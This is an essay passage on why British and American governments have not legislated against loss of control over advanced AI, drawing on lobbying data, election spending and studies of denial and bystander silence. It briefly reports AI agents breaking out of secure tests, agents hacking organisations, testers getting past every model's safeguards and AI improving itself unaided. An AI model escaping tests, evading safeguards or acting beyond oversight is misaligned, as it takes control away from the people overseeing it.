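Another LessWrong reader objected that "the government" is too large and diffuse to know anything complicated. British ministers are easier to assess, because they have publicly stated their beliefs about AI and their party, Labour, has a large enough majority to pass laws. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models.

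In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that losing control of advanced AI, particularly AGI, "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". In the speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he also disclosed that existing safeguards were insufficient and that testers could get around those of every model they had examined. Yet he assured companies that government testing was "not a barrier to market access". He announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute, form a team on criminal misuse and work with defence scientists. None of these measures would stop a company from releasing a model that had failed a test.

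Eleven months later a member of parliament asked what the government was doing to develop safety mechanisms for AGI. Kanishka Narayan replied on 21 January 2026 that the possibility of AGI "must be taken seriously" and that the government was preparing for very rapid progress. The only specific work he described was the institute's research. In a House of Lords debate the following week, a peer quoted the institute's warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control" (Westminster Brief, *Superintelligent AI*).

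The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. The next day, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced his own bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Within a week of the bill's introduction, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

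Opposing Sobel's bill is weak evidence of denial. The bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as AI capable of seriously damaging British security, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. That definition might cover a hacking tool far short of superintelligence, and a developer might not know that a system qualified until after building it. A minister could reject the definition and instead require companies to report dangerous test results, but the government had proposed no such law.

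Narayan, by then AI minister with a seat in cabinet, gave a different reason at Labour's autumn conference. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that he claimed Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer who specialises in AI, told Breese that this overstated the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy without permission usually risk a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution.

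Even a real ban on training models in Britain would not keep out models from abroad. When Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) spoke on 12 October of crossing "the threshold into the age of super intelligence", which suggests he did not think copyright law had prevented it. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but did not say what would make a law on frontier models necessary.

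The government's strongest warning came at the end of November, when the AI Security Institute's directors told Burnham that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though they "remain highly uncertain" (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The directors also wrote that no reliable evidence shows current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham repeated the warning to a parliamentary committee and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

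The 10 Downing Street statement *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and a plan to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The agreement would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and use of AI for the public good. The Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber defence, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The statement doesn't say how much of this is for preventing loss of control. In it, the government promises to pass a cyber security bill, but on frontier models it only asks companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation.

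Britain has done more about AI risks than critics sometimes imply. It founded its institute in 2023, before most countries had anything like it, and the institute now has more than a hundred technical experts. Ministers have also been willing to legislate on AI's ordinary effects. Narayan said that he had banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and in February 2025 the government set out plans to outlaw AI tools optimised for making images of child sexual abuse. On loss of control, however, the government has paid for research and sought agreements but has not given itself the power to make developers test a model, report what they find or delay a release.

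Ministers who knew of the institute's findings went almost two years after the Munich speech without producing a bill, so ignorance can't explain the delay. Burnham may be different. When he took office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* He may have paid it little attention, in which case a clear briefing could change his mind. However, the institute's letter reached him just after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so nobody can tell how much of the change was due to the letter.

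### Preparing for disasters wins few votes

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters. They compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party gained votes in counties that had received more relief money after a disaster, but spending on preparedness brought it no detectable gain.

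Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. A president with $10 million could spend it on preparedness and prevent about $150 million of damage, much of it after the next election, or spend it on relief and win some votes at that election. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and about $195 million a year on preparedness.

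The researchers could not assign the spending at random, so counties that received preparedness money may have differed in other ways. The sums were also small enough for many voters to miss. In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), Sean Gailmard and John Patty use a mathematical model to show that even rational voters may decline to reward prevention, because they can't tell useful projects from wasteful ones but can see that a flooded town needs help.

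Voters would find it even harder to recognise useful prevention when the danger is loss of control over AI. They can see that a flood defence worked when the river rises and the town stays dry. If humanity never loses control of AI, no one will know whether a law prevented it or the danger was never real. Politicians also couldn't win votes by sending relief afterwards if the disaster were human extinction. The theory fits the British record fairly well, since ministers passed laws on harms with identifiable victims and paid for research on a harm that has none yet. But it concerns elected politicians, so it doesn't explain any failure by permanent officials to draw up contingency plans.

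### Popular rules that few people vote for

Most people say they want governments to regulate AI. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a British survey the same year by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

These polls measure which side people take once a pollster raises the subject. Votes depend on salience, the weight voters give an issue relative to others. When Gallup asked Americans in 2025 to name the country's most important problem in their own words, hardly any mentioned AI. If 80% of voters favour a law but only 1% would switch parties over it, a politician who ignores the 80% risks few votes. Supporting the law may cause her more trouble with the companies it would regulate.

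By November 2026 this explanation had become weaker in the United States. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in the midterm elections told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The pollsters raised the subject themselves, and they combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills, so the result doesn't show that half the electorate was voting on extinction. Still, American politicians could no longer assume that no candidate would lose votes over AI.

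Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since he took office in July. Low salience therefore explains Kyle's caution in early 2025 better than it explains the lack of a bill at the end of 2026. If ministers held back mainly because voters did not care, they should start passing laws on frontier AI soon after voters start to care. Continued warnings without legislation through 2027 would mean that low salience was not the main obstacle.

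### What one country can achieve alone

Narayan says that no single country can address these challenges, partly because developers distribute increasingly capable models openly across borders. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% and work in Britain accounts for a twentieth of it. A British ban would lower the chance to 1.9% at best, while an international agreement that halved the risk everywhere would lower it to 1%. Britain would bear the burden of its own ban, but over 99% of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all would prefer an agreement. Fear of falling behind China makes the United States even less willing to go first.

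Even so, reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 69,000 expected deaths in Britain, enough to justify considerable expense. The better objection to acting alone is that researchers could move abroad and continue the same work, so the risk might not fall. Mondaq similarly argues that an emergency "kill switch" for AI models, an idea the British government rejected, would work only if countries agreed on when and how to use it.

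The objection applies much more to bans and switches than to other measures. Without waiting for anyone, Britain could require companies to report serious incidents as a condition of selling AI to British customers, and tell every government department to plan for a sudden jump in capabilities. It also has more influence than most countries its size, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

Burnham's G20 plan is a reasonable response to a partly international problem, but its timing is harder to defend. The leaders meet in November 2027, and Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, AI systems would by then complete tasks eight times as long as in November 2026. The smaller steps Britain can take alone would be most useful during that year.

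### A town that knew about climate change

For *Living in Denial* (2011), the sociologist Kari Norgaard spent the winter of 2000–01 in a town in western Norway that she called Bygdaby. The snow came late, the ski slopes relied on artificial snow, and the lake ice was too thin for fishing. Residents accepted that global warming was a danger and mentioned it when they chatted about the weather, but the town's politics and daily life carried on as usual.

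Norgaard concluded that the residents did not lack information. She found in interviews that thinking about climate change made them feel afraid and helpless, and also guilty because Norway owed much of its wealth to oil. They avoided these feelings by changing the subject, saying that Norway was a small country, and pointing out that Americans were worse. She borrowed Cohen's term "implicatory denial" but argued that people produced it together, through shared habits about what to discuss and where.

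The remark about Norway's size resembles Narayan's argument that no country can manage AI alone. Both are true, but they can end a conversation before anyone asks what a small country could still do. Agendas and standard replies also shape what government offices pay attention to. When MPs asked Narayan about safety mechanisms and about coordination between departments, he acknowledged the danger both times and then described research. Written answers like these can satisfy parliamentary procedure without requiring anyone to make a decision.

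The comparison is limited, partly because a ministry has no feelings to protect, although its staff do. No one in Bygdaby had the job of dealing with climate change, whereas Britain employs more than a hundred experts on advanced AI, and MPs can keep questioning ministers until they get a better answer. The residents could also see that the snow was missing, while officials have to infer the risk of losing control of AI from tests and arguments. Norgaard's study makes it plausible that people can know about a danger for years, without lying about it, and still not act. It doesn't explain why a particular cabinet has not passed a law, which the lack of votes and the need for other countries' cooperation explain more directly.

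### Inaction that is not denial

A government that appears to be doing nothing may be preparing in secret. Kyle said that Britain would share the institute's test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, and plans for responding to a dangerous AI system could reasonably be secret too. Secret work still needs staff and money, and a committee of MPs with security clearance could confirm that it exists without revealing the details. The creation of a cabinet committee in November 2026 suggests that ministers had no equivalent forum before, though officials may have been planning without one. Secrecy can't explain the missing bill, because companies need to see a law to obey it.

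Ministers may also be waiting for better evidence. This is sensible if they fund the research, say what finding would change their minds, and could still act in time once they had it. Britain funds the research, but it has not publicly said what finding would be enough, since "wherever necessary" could mean anything. The institute's letter also casts doubt on whether ministers could act in time. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones, which could lead to AI that improves itself without human involvement. The letter warns that signs of this may appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. If so, ministers who wait for clear signs may see them too late to act. They could avoid this by choosing an earlier trigger, such as the share of a company's research that AI carries out unaided, and drafting the bill in advance.

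Finally, a government may understand the danger and openly decide to accept it. Governments often do this, for instance when they permit driving at speeds that they know will kill some people. A minister could tell Parliament that the institute's experts see a real chance of losing control, that strict rules would mean less investment and fewer medical advances for Britain, and that she has chosen the investment and the advances. Many people would think her wrong, but her decision would follow from her beliefs, and voters could judge her by it. British ministers have not said this. Kyle told his audience in Munich that the loss of control must be avoided at all costs, which rules out accepting the risk in return for growth.

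## Commercial, national and party interests in not knowing

If a danger later does harm, voters can more easily blame a minister who openly accepted it than one who never looked into it, because the latter can say that nobody knew. Ignorance can therefore be useful, and different groups have reasons to avoid different facts about AI. A company that sells AI has little reason to hide how capable its products are, but may not want officials to study their harms. A government that wants to beat China, or a party that dislikes technology billionaires, may prefer to avoid other facts.

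### Strategic ignorance and honest doubt

The sociologist Linsey McGoey defines strategic ignorance as "the ability to exploit the unknowns in any environment to gain or maintain power", according to the University of Essex's *Ignorance should be no defence when things go wrong* (2019). One of her examples is Rupert Murdoch, who claimed to know nothing of the crimes behind the phone-hacking scandal at his British newspapers. McGoey told the magazine New Humanist that psychologists and behavioural economists use the term more narrowly, to mean a person's own avoidance of uncomfortable facts. Her definition also covers people who know the facts and benefit because others don't.

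McGoey (2012) argues that in the financial crisis, silence about alarming facts first allowed profitable business to continue, and people later used it to avoid liability. Courts can partly remedy this through the "ostrich instruction", a name that *The Unknowers* (McGoey, 2019) dates to the 1860s. It allows a jury to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but voters have no equivalent rule for ministers.

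Decision theory helps explain when avoiding knowledge is suspicious. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that someone who only wants to choose well never expects to lose by looking at free evidence, since at worst it leaves her choice unchanged. She has a reason to refuse it if others would use it against her, or if having it would oblige her to act. But real evidence takes time to consider, so an MP who turns down a 45-minute briefing may just be busy.

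A critic who calls an official's ignorance strategic needs evidence that the official turned down an easy chance to find out, and that the answer could have harmed her interests. Uneven standards, such as demanding proof of AI's dangers while accepting forecasts of its benefits, strengthen the case. The best evidence would be a document, such as an email advising against a study because the department would have to publish the results. An official with honest doubts asks for the study and accepts awkward findings. Having an interest proves little by itself, because almost everyone with a view on AI has one.

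People can have an interest in not knowing even when neither money nor power is at stake. *Juggling ambiguity in sustained ignoring work* (Essén and Alvesson, 2026) examines a university that persistently dismissed warnings. The research it reviews found that people avoid knowing things to escape liability, but also to protect relationships and spare themselves anxiety.

### Lobbyists in Washington

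The fullest count of AI lobbyists comes from Public Citizen, an American consumer group that campaigns for regulation. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) identifies 3,570 lobbyists whose federal disclosures for 2025 mentioned AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles, or nearly seven for every member of Congress. They made up 26% of all registered lobbyists, up from 11% (1,332) in 2022. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings, and unions, universities and advocacy groups for the rest. The US Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55).

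These figures don't show how many people are paid to play down AI's dangers. They include any lobbyist who listed one of the three subjects once in a year, even if she spent the rest of the year on taxes. Software companies made up less than a third of the corporate activity. The list also includes the American Hospital Association and Walmart, which may want payment rules or cheaper electricity and have no position on frontier models. But a keyword search misses lobbyists who wrote only "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres.

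Politico reported in 2024 that a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta was telling Congress that AI was mainly a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. This lobbying may have had some effect. Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had said in 2023 that AI "freaked" him out, was by then co-chair of the House task force on AI and unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on advanced models. His Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, who had talked with IBM and its allies for months, said that AI's possible harms did not include "an army of evil robots" and that his colleagues had become more realistic.

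Lieu's doubt looks honest, because he said what would change his mind, which was knowing what specific harm a law would prevent. Obernolte's remark is more dismissive, since few of the scientists who warn about losing control of AI are worried about robot armies. But he also opposed licensing frontier models, a policy that a well-informed person could reject.

Politico's timeline doesn't show that lobbyists changed either man's mind. Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte a master's in AI, so they could judge the arguments better than most of their colleagues. The initial shock of ChatGPT had worn off by 2024 and no catastrophe had followed, which may have reassured people who never met a lobbyist. Lobbyists also choose whom to visit, and often prefer people who already lean their way. A good test would compare members who met lobbyists with similar members who didn't, but federal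 disclosures name the clients and subjects, not the individual members contacted.

Congress's failure to pass a law is also weak evidence. Lawmakers and lobbyists cited it in calling the industry's campaign a success, according to ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*. But lobbyists have to persuade clients that their fees are worthwhile, and Congress fails to pass most bills on most subjects. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it. If that many already have other reasons to vote no, a company that opposes regulation doesn't have to convince anyone that AI is safe. Lobbying can therefore influence the law without making anyone more ignorant, though it can also leave members with a one-sided picture, especially in offices with too few staff to check lobbyists' claims.

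### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of AI-funded political groups opposed each other in the 2026 US midterm elections, mainly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come mostly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published two days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
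|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter oversight |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

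The Leading the Future network announced commitments of $140 million, but the campaign finance tracker Citation Needed counts $80.8 million raised and $37.3 million spent. Pledges are not always paid, and Brockman withdrew one of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected. Public First has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

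Leading the Future's success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It lost several riskier races, including one for the Senate in South Carolina, a strongly Republican state. Its best-known victory was the June defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. But Public First spent nearly twice as much on Bores's side, so money alone can't explain the result. The network also didn't reliably get the policies it wanted. It spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

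Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* quotes Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, as saying that Leading the Future tried to "intimidate" lawmakers out of supporting AI safety. An intimidated legislator still knows about the risk, though, and only stops mentioning it. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the spending also made AI a more visible issue for voters, so it may have had the opposite effect from the one Haworth describes.

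The midterms also show that not all AI companies benefit from officials' ignorance about AI. Anthropic funded candidates who want closer supervision of the AI industry. It may have done so because large companies can afford to follow rules that smaller rivals can't, but even with that motive, it gains when legislators know more about the dangers of AI.

### Mulgan's charge of distraction

AI companies have publicly warned that AI could cause extinction, which would be puzzling if they wanted officials to stay ignorant of its dangers. Geoff Mulgan, who ran Tony Blair's strategy unit, argues in *The AI distraction machine* (2026) that the companies face a contradiction. They must describe AI as transformative to raise capital, but the more transformative it is, the less plausible it becomes that private companies should be in charge of it. He thinks they resolve this by talking about risk in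 ways that delay binding rules.

Mulgan lists seven tactics that companies use. They distract politicians with ethics centres and voluntary testing, amplify vague talk of extinction, and make the technology seem mysterious, as when OpenAI's Sam Altman called AGI "magic intelligence in the sky". They call for regulation in public while lobbying against it in private. They also place their own people in key jobs, threaten to take investment elsewhere, and block new institutions that could challenge them. As a result, he says, politicians spend their time on the end of humanity instead of on facial recognition or copyright.

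His argument resembles what Rayner called diversion, in which one activity draws attention away from another. A government can be well briefed on the risk of extinction and host a summit about it, as Britain's has, and still have no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

The argument's weakness is that nearly any behaviour fits it. Mulgan can read a company's opposition to a law as blocking and its support as a feint. But a company that sincerely feared extinction and didn't want to fall behind its rivals might also sign statements, fund research and resist rules that applied only to itself. Mulgan offers no internal documents that would show which explanation is right. His claim that talk of extinction displaces present harms is also hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, in which extinction headlines did not consistently reduce concern about those harms.

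The charge of feinting is easier to check, because a critic can compare what a company asks for in public with what it does about a particular bill. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on such models. This resembles a feint but is not a clear example, because OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and SB 1047 did not create a licence. A company that opposed every specific bill, state and federal, over many years would be a much stronger example.

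Mulgan also cites China against the claim that regulation drives AI away. China has passed increasingly elaborate rules on AI, he says, and still produced DeepSeek, a cheap and capable family of models. This shows that advanced AI can develop under some regulation, but not that it could develop under a duty to delay dangerous models, since China's rules deal largely with other things.

### Racing China

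A government that wants to win a technological race has strong reasons to learn what AI can do, including how its own models compare with foreign ones and how an army might use them. Evidence that the race itself is dangerous is much less welcome, because it weakens the case for competing.

Suppose an official considers an AI catastrophe ten times as bad as a lasting Chinese lead, and believes that racing makes a Chinese lead 20 percentage points less likely. Racing is worthwhile as long as it adds less than two points to the chance of catastrophe (20 ÷ 10 = 2). A study that estimated the added risk at one point would not change her policy, but an estimate of three points would give her reason to abandon it. She should want to see the study if she has not yet committed herself, but if she has promised voters that America will win, she has a reason to hope that nobody commissions it.

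American officials have often publicly put speed ahead of safety. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". The administration titled its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. Democrats use similar language. Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, said he had concerns about AI but emphasised "preserving American innovation and competitiveness", as NDTV Profit reports.

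The same July plan directed agencies to evaluate frontier models for national security threats and called for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, so the government is not neglecting AI as a whole. Racing with China also draws attention to some risks, such as the theft of American models or their use in foreign cyberattacks. The risk of an American system escaping American control is the most likely to go unexamined, because no foreign enemy is to blame for it and moving faster doesn't reduce it.

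Officials who put the AI race with China first may be right, and their statements alone can't show that they are avoiding evidence. Comparing the standards of proof they apply to different forecasts would tell us more. Neither a forecast that China will overtake the United States in AI nor a forecast that humans will lose control of AI can be checked against past cases. An official who acts on the first but demands proof of the second is applying uneven standards, unless she can explain the difference.

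Senator Bernie Sanders rejects the arms race framing. In April 2026 he brought American and Chinese experts together at the Capitol and called for a treaty against uncontrollable superintelligence. Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, compares the case for cooperation to the lesson of nuclear weapons, that no country can protect itself alone from a technology that could cause catastrophe everywhere. Enforcing such a treaty would be hard, but the comparison shows why a government in a race still needs evidence about AI's risks. If a Chinese system could escape control and harm Americans, American officials should want China to have that evidence too.

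Fear of China may also be losing its political usefulness. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes said after the midterms that "beat China" did not resonate where the party needed it to (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*). This is weak evidence, because it is one lobbyist's explanation of a defeat and voters had many other reasons to reject the Republicans.

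### Is AI denial a problem of the left?

Bregman accuses the left of denying AI now as the right once denied climate change, and his evidence is mostly statements by intellectuals. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models, and in 2023 Noam Chomsky called ChatGPT a "lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". Bregman says these critics believed the technology would soon stall, and that events have proved them wrong.

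Bregman's best example is a finding that many people repeated because it suited them. A study from MIT appeared to show that 95% of companies' AI pilots brought no measurable return. Bregman says that the 95% included the 80% of companies that had never run a pilot. So of every 100 companies, 20 ran a pilot and five succeeded, a success rate of 25%. That is still unimpressive, but five times the headline rate. People apparently did not check this figure as they would have checked a flattering one from an AI company.

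Bregman stretches the word "denial" too far when he calls demands for a moratorium "the left's version of climate denial". The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues for halting new computing capacity for training the largest models because it takes superintelligence seriously. It describes AI agents breaking out of secure tests and warns readers not to dismiss the consequences as science fiction. A moratorium might fail, as Bregman predicts, if companies moved their data centres abroad. That would make it a bad policy, but its supporters are not denying any fact about AI.

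Nate Silver made an earlier version of the complaint in *It's time to come to grips with AI*, which *The Silver Bulletin Year in Review* dates to 27 January 2025. His description of "political types" as largely clueless about AI can apply to any party. He also wrote, in a passage that a reader quotes in Silver's *SBSQ #17*, that he saw no inherent trade-off between attention to medium-sized risks and to existential ones. This matters particularly for the left, whose writers often set the two against each other. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) tells readers that they needn't wait for a future catastrophe because AI is already doing damage. It argues that overstating AI's abilities has encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. That is a serious point about reliability, and it is compatible with worrying about later systems.

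In September 2026 David Futrelle made a narrower accusation in *The Nation* about some progressive critics of AI. He had expected such critics to amplify the alarm after AI agents hacked several organisations that summer, but a "surprisingly large subset" dismissed the reports as marketing. Some said the same of Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic. Futrelle asks how Coxon could be promoting the company by denouncing it as he left. However, Futrelle was describing people on social media, not legislators, and he was writing in one of the left's main magazines.

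Some on the right dismissed the same warning for different reasons. The Daily Wire's *Only a Few People Win From AI Hysteria. Everyone Else Loses* stressed that Coxon was new at Anthropic, held no senior post and lacked an impressive technical background. These are fair points about Coxon, but they don't address the warning itself. Futrelle reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

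Elected politicians don't fit Bregman's pattern well. Sanders calls AI "a runaway train with no brakes". Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House as Democrats in November. Among Republicans, President Trump called the warnings a hoax, but Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Voters' concern was similar across parties in a 2025 Pew poll, with half of each party's supporters more concerned than excited about AI, according to Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026).

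Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI expected large differences between parties when she began briefing British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026), she reports that party generally did not explain how a meeting went. A background in computer science, or an interest in problems that require coordination, such as climate change, mattered more. Her sample includes only people who agreed to meet her, so it may hide differences between the parties' least interested members.

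### Does reasoning protect identity?

The usual psychological explanation for partisan denial is identity-protective reasoning, in which people judge evidence by whether it supports what their group believes. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017). They showed Americans a table of results from an invented trial of a skin cream. Of the patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. Many people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. Comparing rates gives the correct answer, which is that the cream did harm, because 75% of users improved (223 ÷ 298) against 84% of the others (107 ÷ 128).

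Other participants saw the same kind of numbers presented as evidence on whether banning concealed handguns had reduced crime. More numerate participants did better on the skin cream question. On the handgun question, numeracy helped much more when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones. If this applied to AI, better briefings could widen the gap between the parties.

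Later studies cast doubt on the result. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021), did not clearly reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, by Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023), looked for it in a large representative sample of Americans and did not find it. These studies challenge the claim that skill makes bias worse, but leave open the simpler claim that people are less critical of findings they like.

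Even that claim is hard to prove. Liberals and conservatives start with different beliefs about guns, and anyone has reason to check a surprising result more carefully, so experiments that compare the parties can't easily separate the effect of loyalty from that of prior belief. The same problem arises with AI. A left-wing editor may doubt a company's claims out of loyalty to the left, or because technology companies have misled her before.

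Beliefs about AI are also hard to explain by party identity. Someone who dislikes technology billionaires can call their product a fraud or a menace to humanity. Both claims attack the billionaires, so loyalty to the left doesn't determine which one she believes. That may be why left-wing politicians could adopt Sanders's warnings without changing sides. Republicans have a similar choice between the president's enthusiasm for AI and their own voters' distrust of it. Party identity probably influences whom people trust on AI more than what they think AI can do.

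### Which neglect each interest predicts

If these interests cause neglect, each should produce a recognisable pattern, and some evidence would count against it.

| Interest | Unwelcome knowledge | Expected neglect | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Harms that would justify costly rules or lawsuits | Interpretive or implicatory denial of ordinary harms and existential risk; capabilities stay prominent | AI companies pay to elect people who want binding rules |
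| National | Signs that American AI could escape control | Denial of existential risk; close attention to capabilities and foreign threats | Officials publish test results that embarrass American developers |
| Party | Whatever would vindicate an opponent | Denial of capabilities among some left-wing writers, and of existential risk among some Republicans | Members of one party disagree as much as the parties do |

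Anthropic's donations to Public First are consistent with the other evidence against a single commercial motive, and disagreements within both American parties are evidence against party identity as an explanation. The national motive best fits the Trump administration's conduct, but it explains little about Britain, which has warned about losing control of AI and is not leading the AI race.

None of the interests in the table explains why some officials simply don't know what AI can do. AI companies want customers in government, and a government racing China wants its officials to understand the technology. Neither benefits when a parliamentary aide believes that ChatGPT is good only for recipes, so a lack of time remains a better explanation for her belief.

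## Keeping silent because others are silent

A cabinet can ignore a danger that most of its members take seriously, even if none of them gains by ignoring it. Suppose 12 of 20 ministers privately think that AI could cause human extinction, but each believes that only one or two colleagues agree. None of the 12 raises the subject, because each expects to lose the argument and look foolish. The meeting ends without anyone mentioning extinction, so every minister leaves more certain that the others aren't worried.

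This is pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately hold a view but each wrongly believes that the others do not. In 1993, the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller described a well-known case at Princeton University. Students felt less comfortable with drinking on campus than they thought the average student did, so as a group they had misjudged one another. Learning what other students thought might have corrected that mistake, but more facts about drinking would not have.

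### Smoke in a waiting room

The classic experiment on how groups react to a possible danger is Bibb Latané and John Darley's *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They invited male students at Columbia University to discuss life at an urban university. While the students filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room, the researchers let smoke in through a vent in the wall. They ended the experiment after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to obscure vision.

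| Who was in the room | Who reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 18 of 24 students (75%) |
| Three students | Somebody in 3 of 8 groups (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 1 of 10 students (10%) |

If students in groups had behaved like students on their own, all three would have stayed silent in about 1.6% of the groups (0.25³), and somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98%.

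Latané and Darley thought that each student tried to look calm while he worked out what the smoke was, and saw others looking calm too. In interviews, many of the students who had said nothing explained that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two suspected it was a truth gas. Nearly all denied that the other people in the room had influenced them.

These answers don't quite fit the definition of pluralistic ignorance, because the silent students said they had stopped believing there was a fire. They may have been saving face. But if they were telling the truth, other people's silence can remove a private worry as well as hide it, and a later survey of a ministry where nobody spoke up might find that nobody was worried.

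The experiment was small, with ten students in its most striking condition. Some students may also have stayed silent because they expected someone else to report the smoke, not because they misjudged what the others thought. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of many such studies and found that bystanders inhibit people less when an emergency is clearly dangerous. The risk of extinction from AI is ambiguous, more like the first wisps of smoke than a visible fire.

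### The fire-alarm argument

Yudkowsky applied the experiment to AI in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but is useful because it creates common knowledge. Everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He predicted that no event would do the same for AGI, that progress would stay open to interpretation until very late, and that people who waited until it was respectable to worry would wait too long.

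Yudkowsky supported this with cases in which even the inventors of a technology had not expected it. Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium very unlikely three years before he oversaw the first one. These cases show that experts can be surprised, but Yudkowsky chose them for that purpose. Experts have also predicted breakthroughs that never arrived. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within twenty years machines would do any work a man could do.

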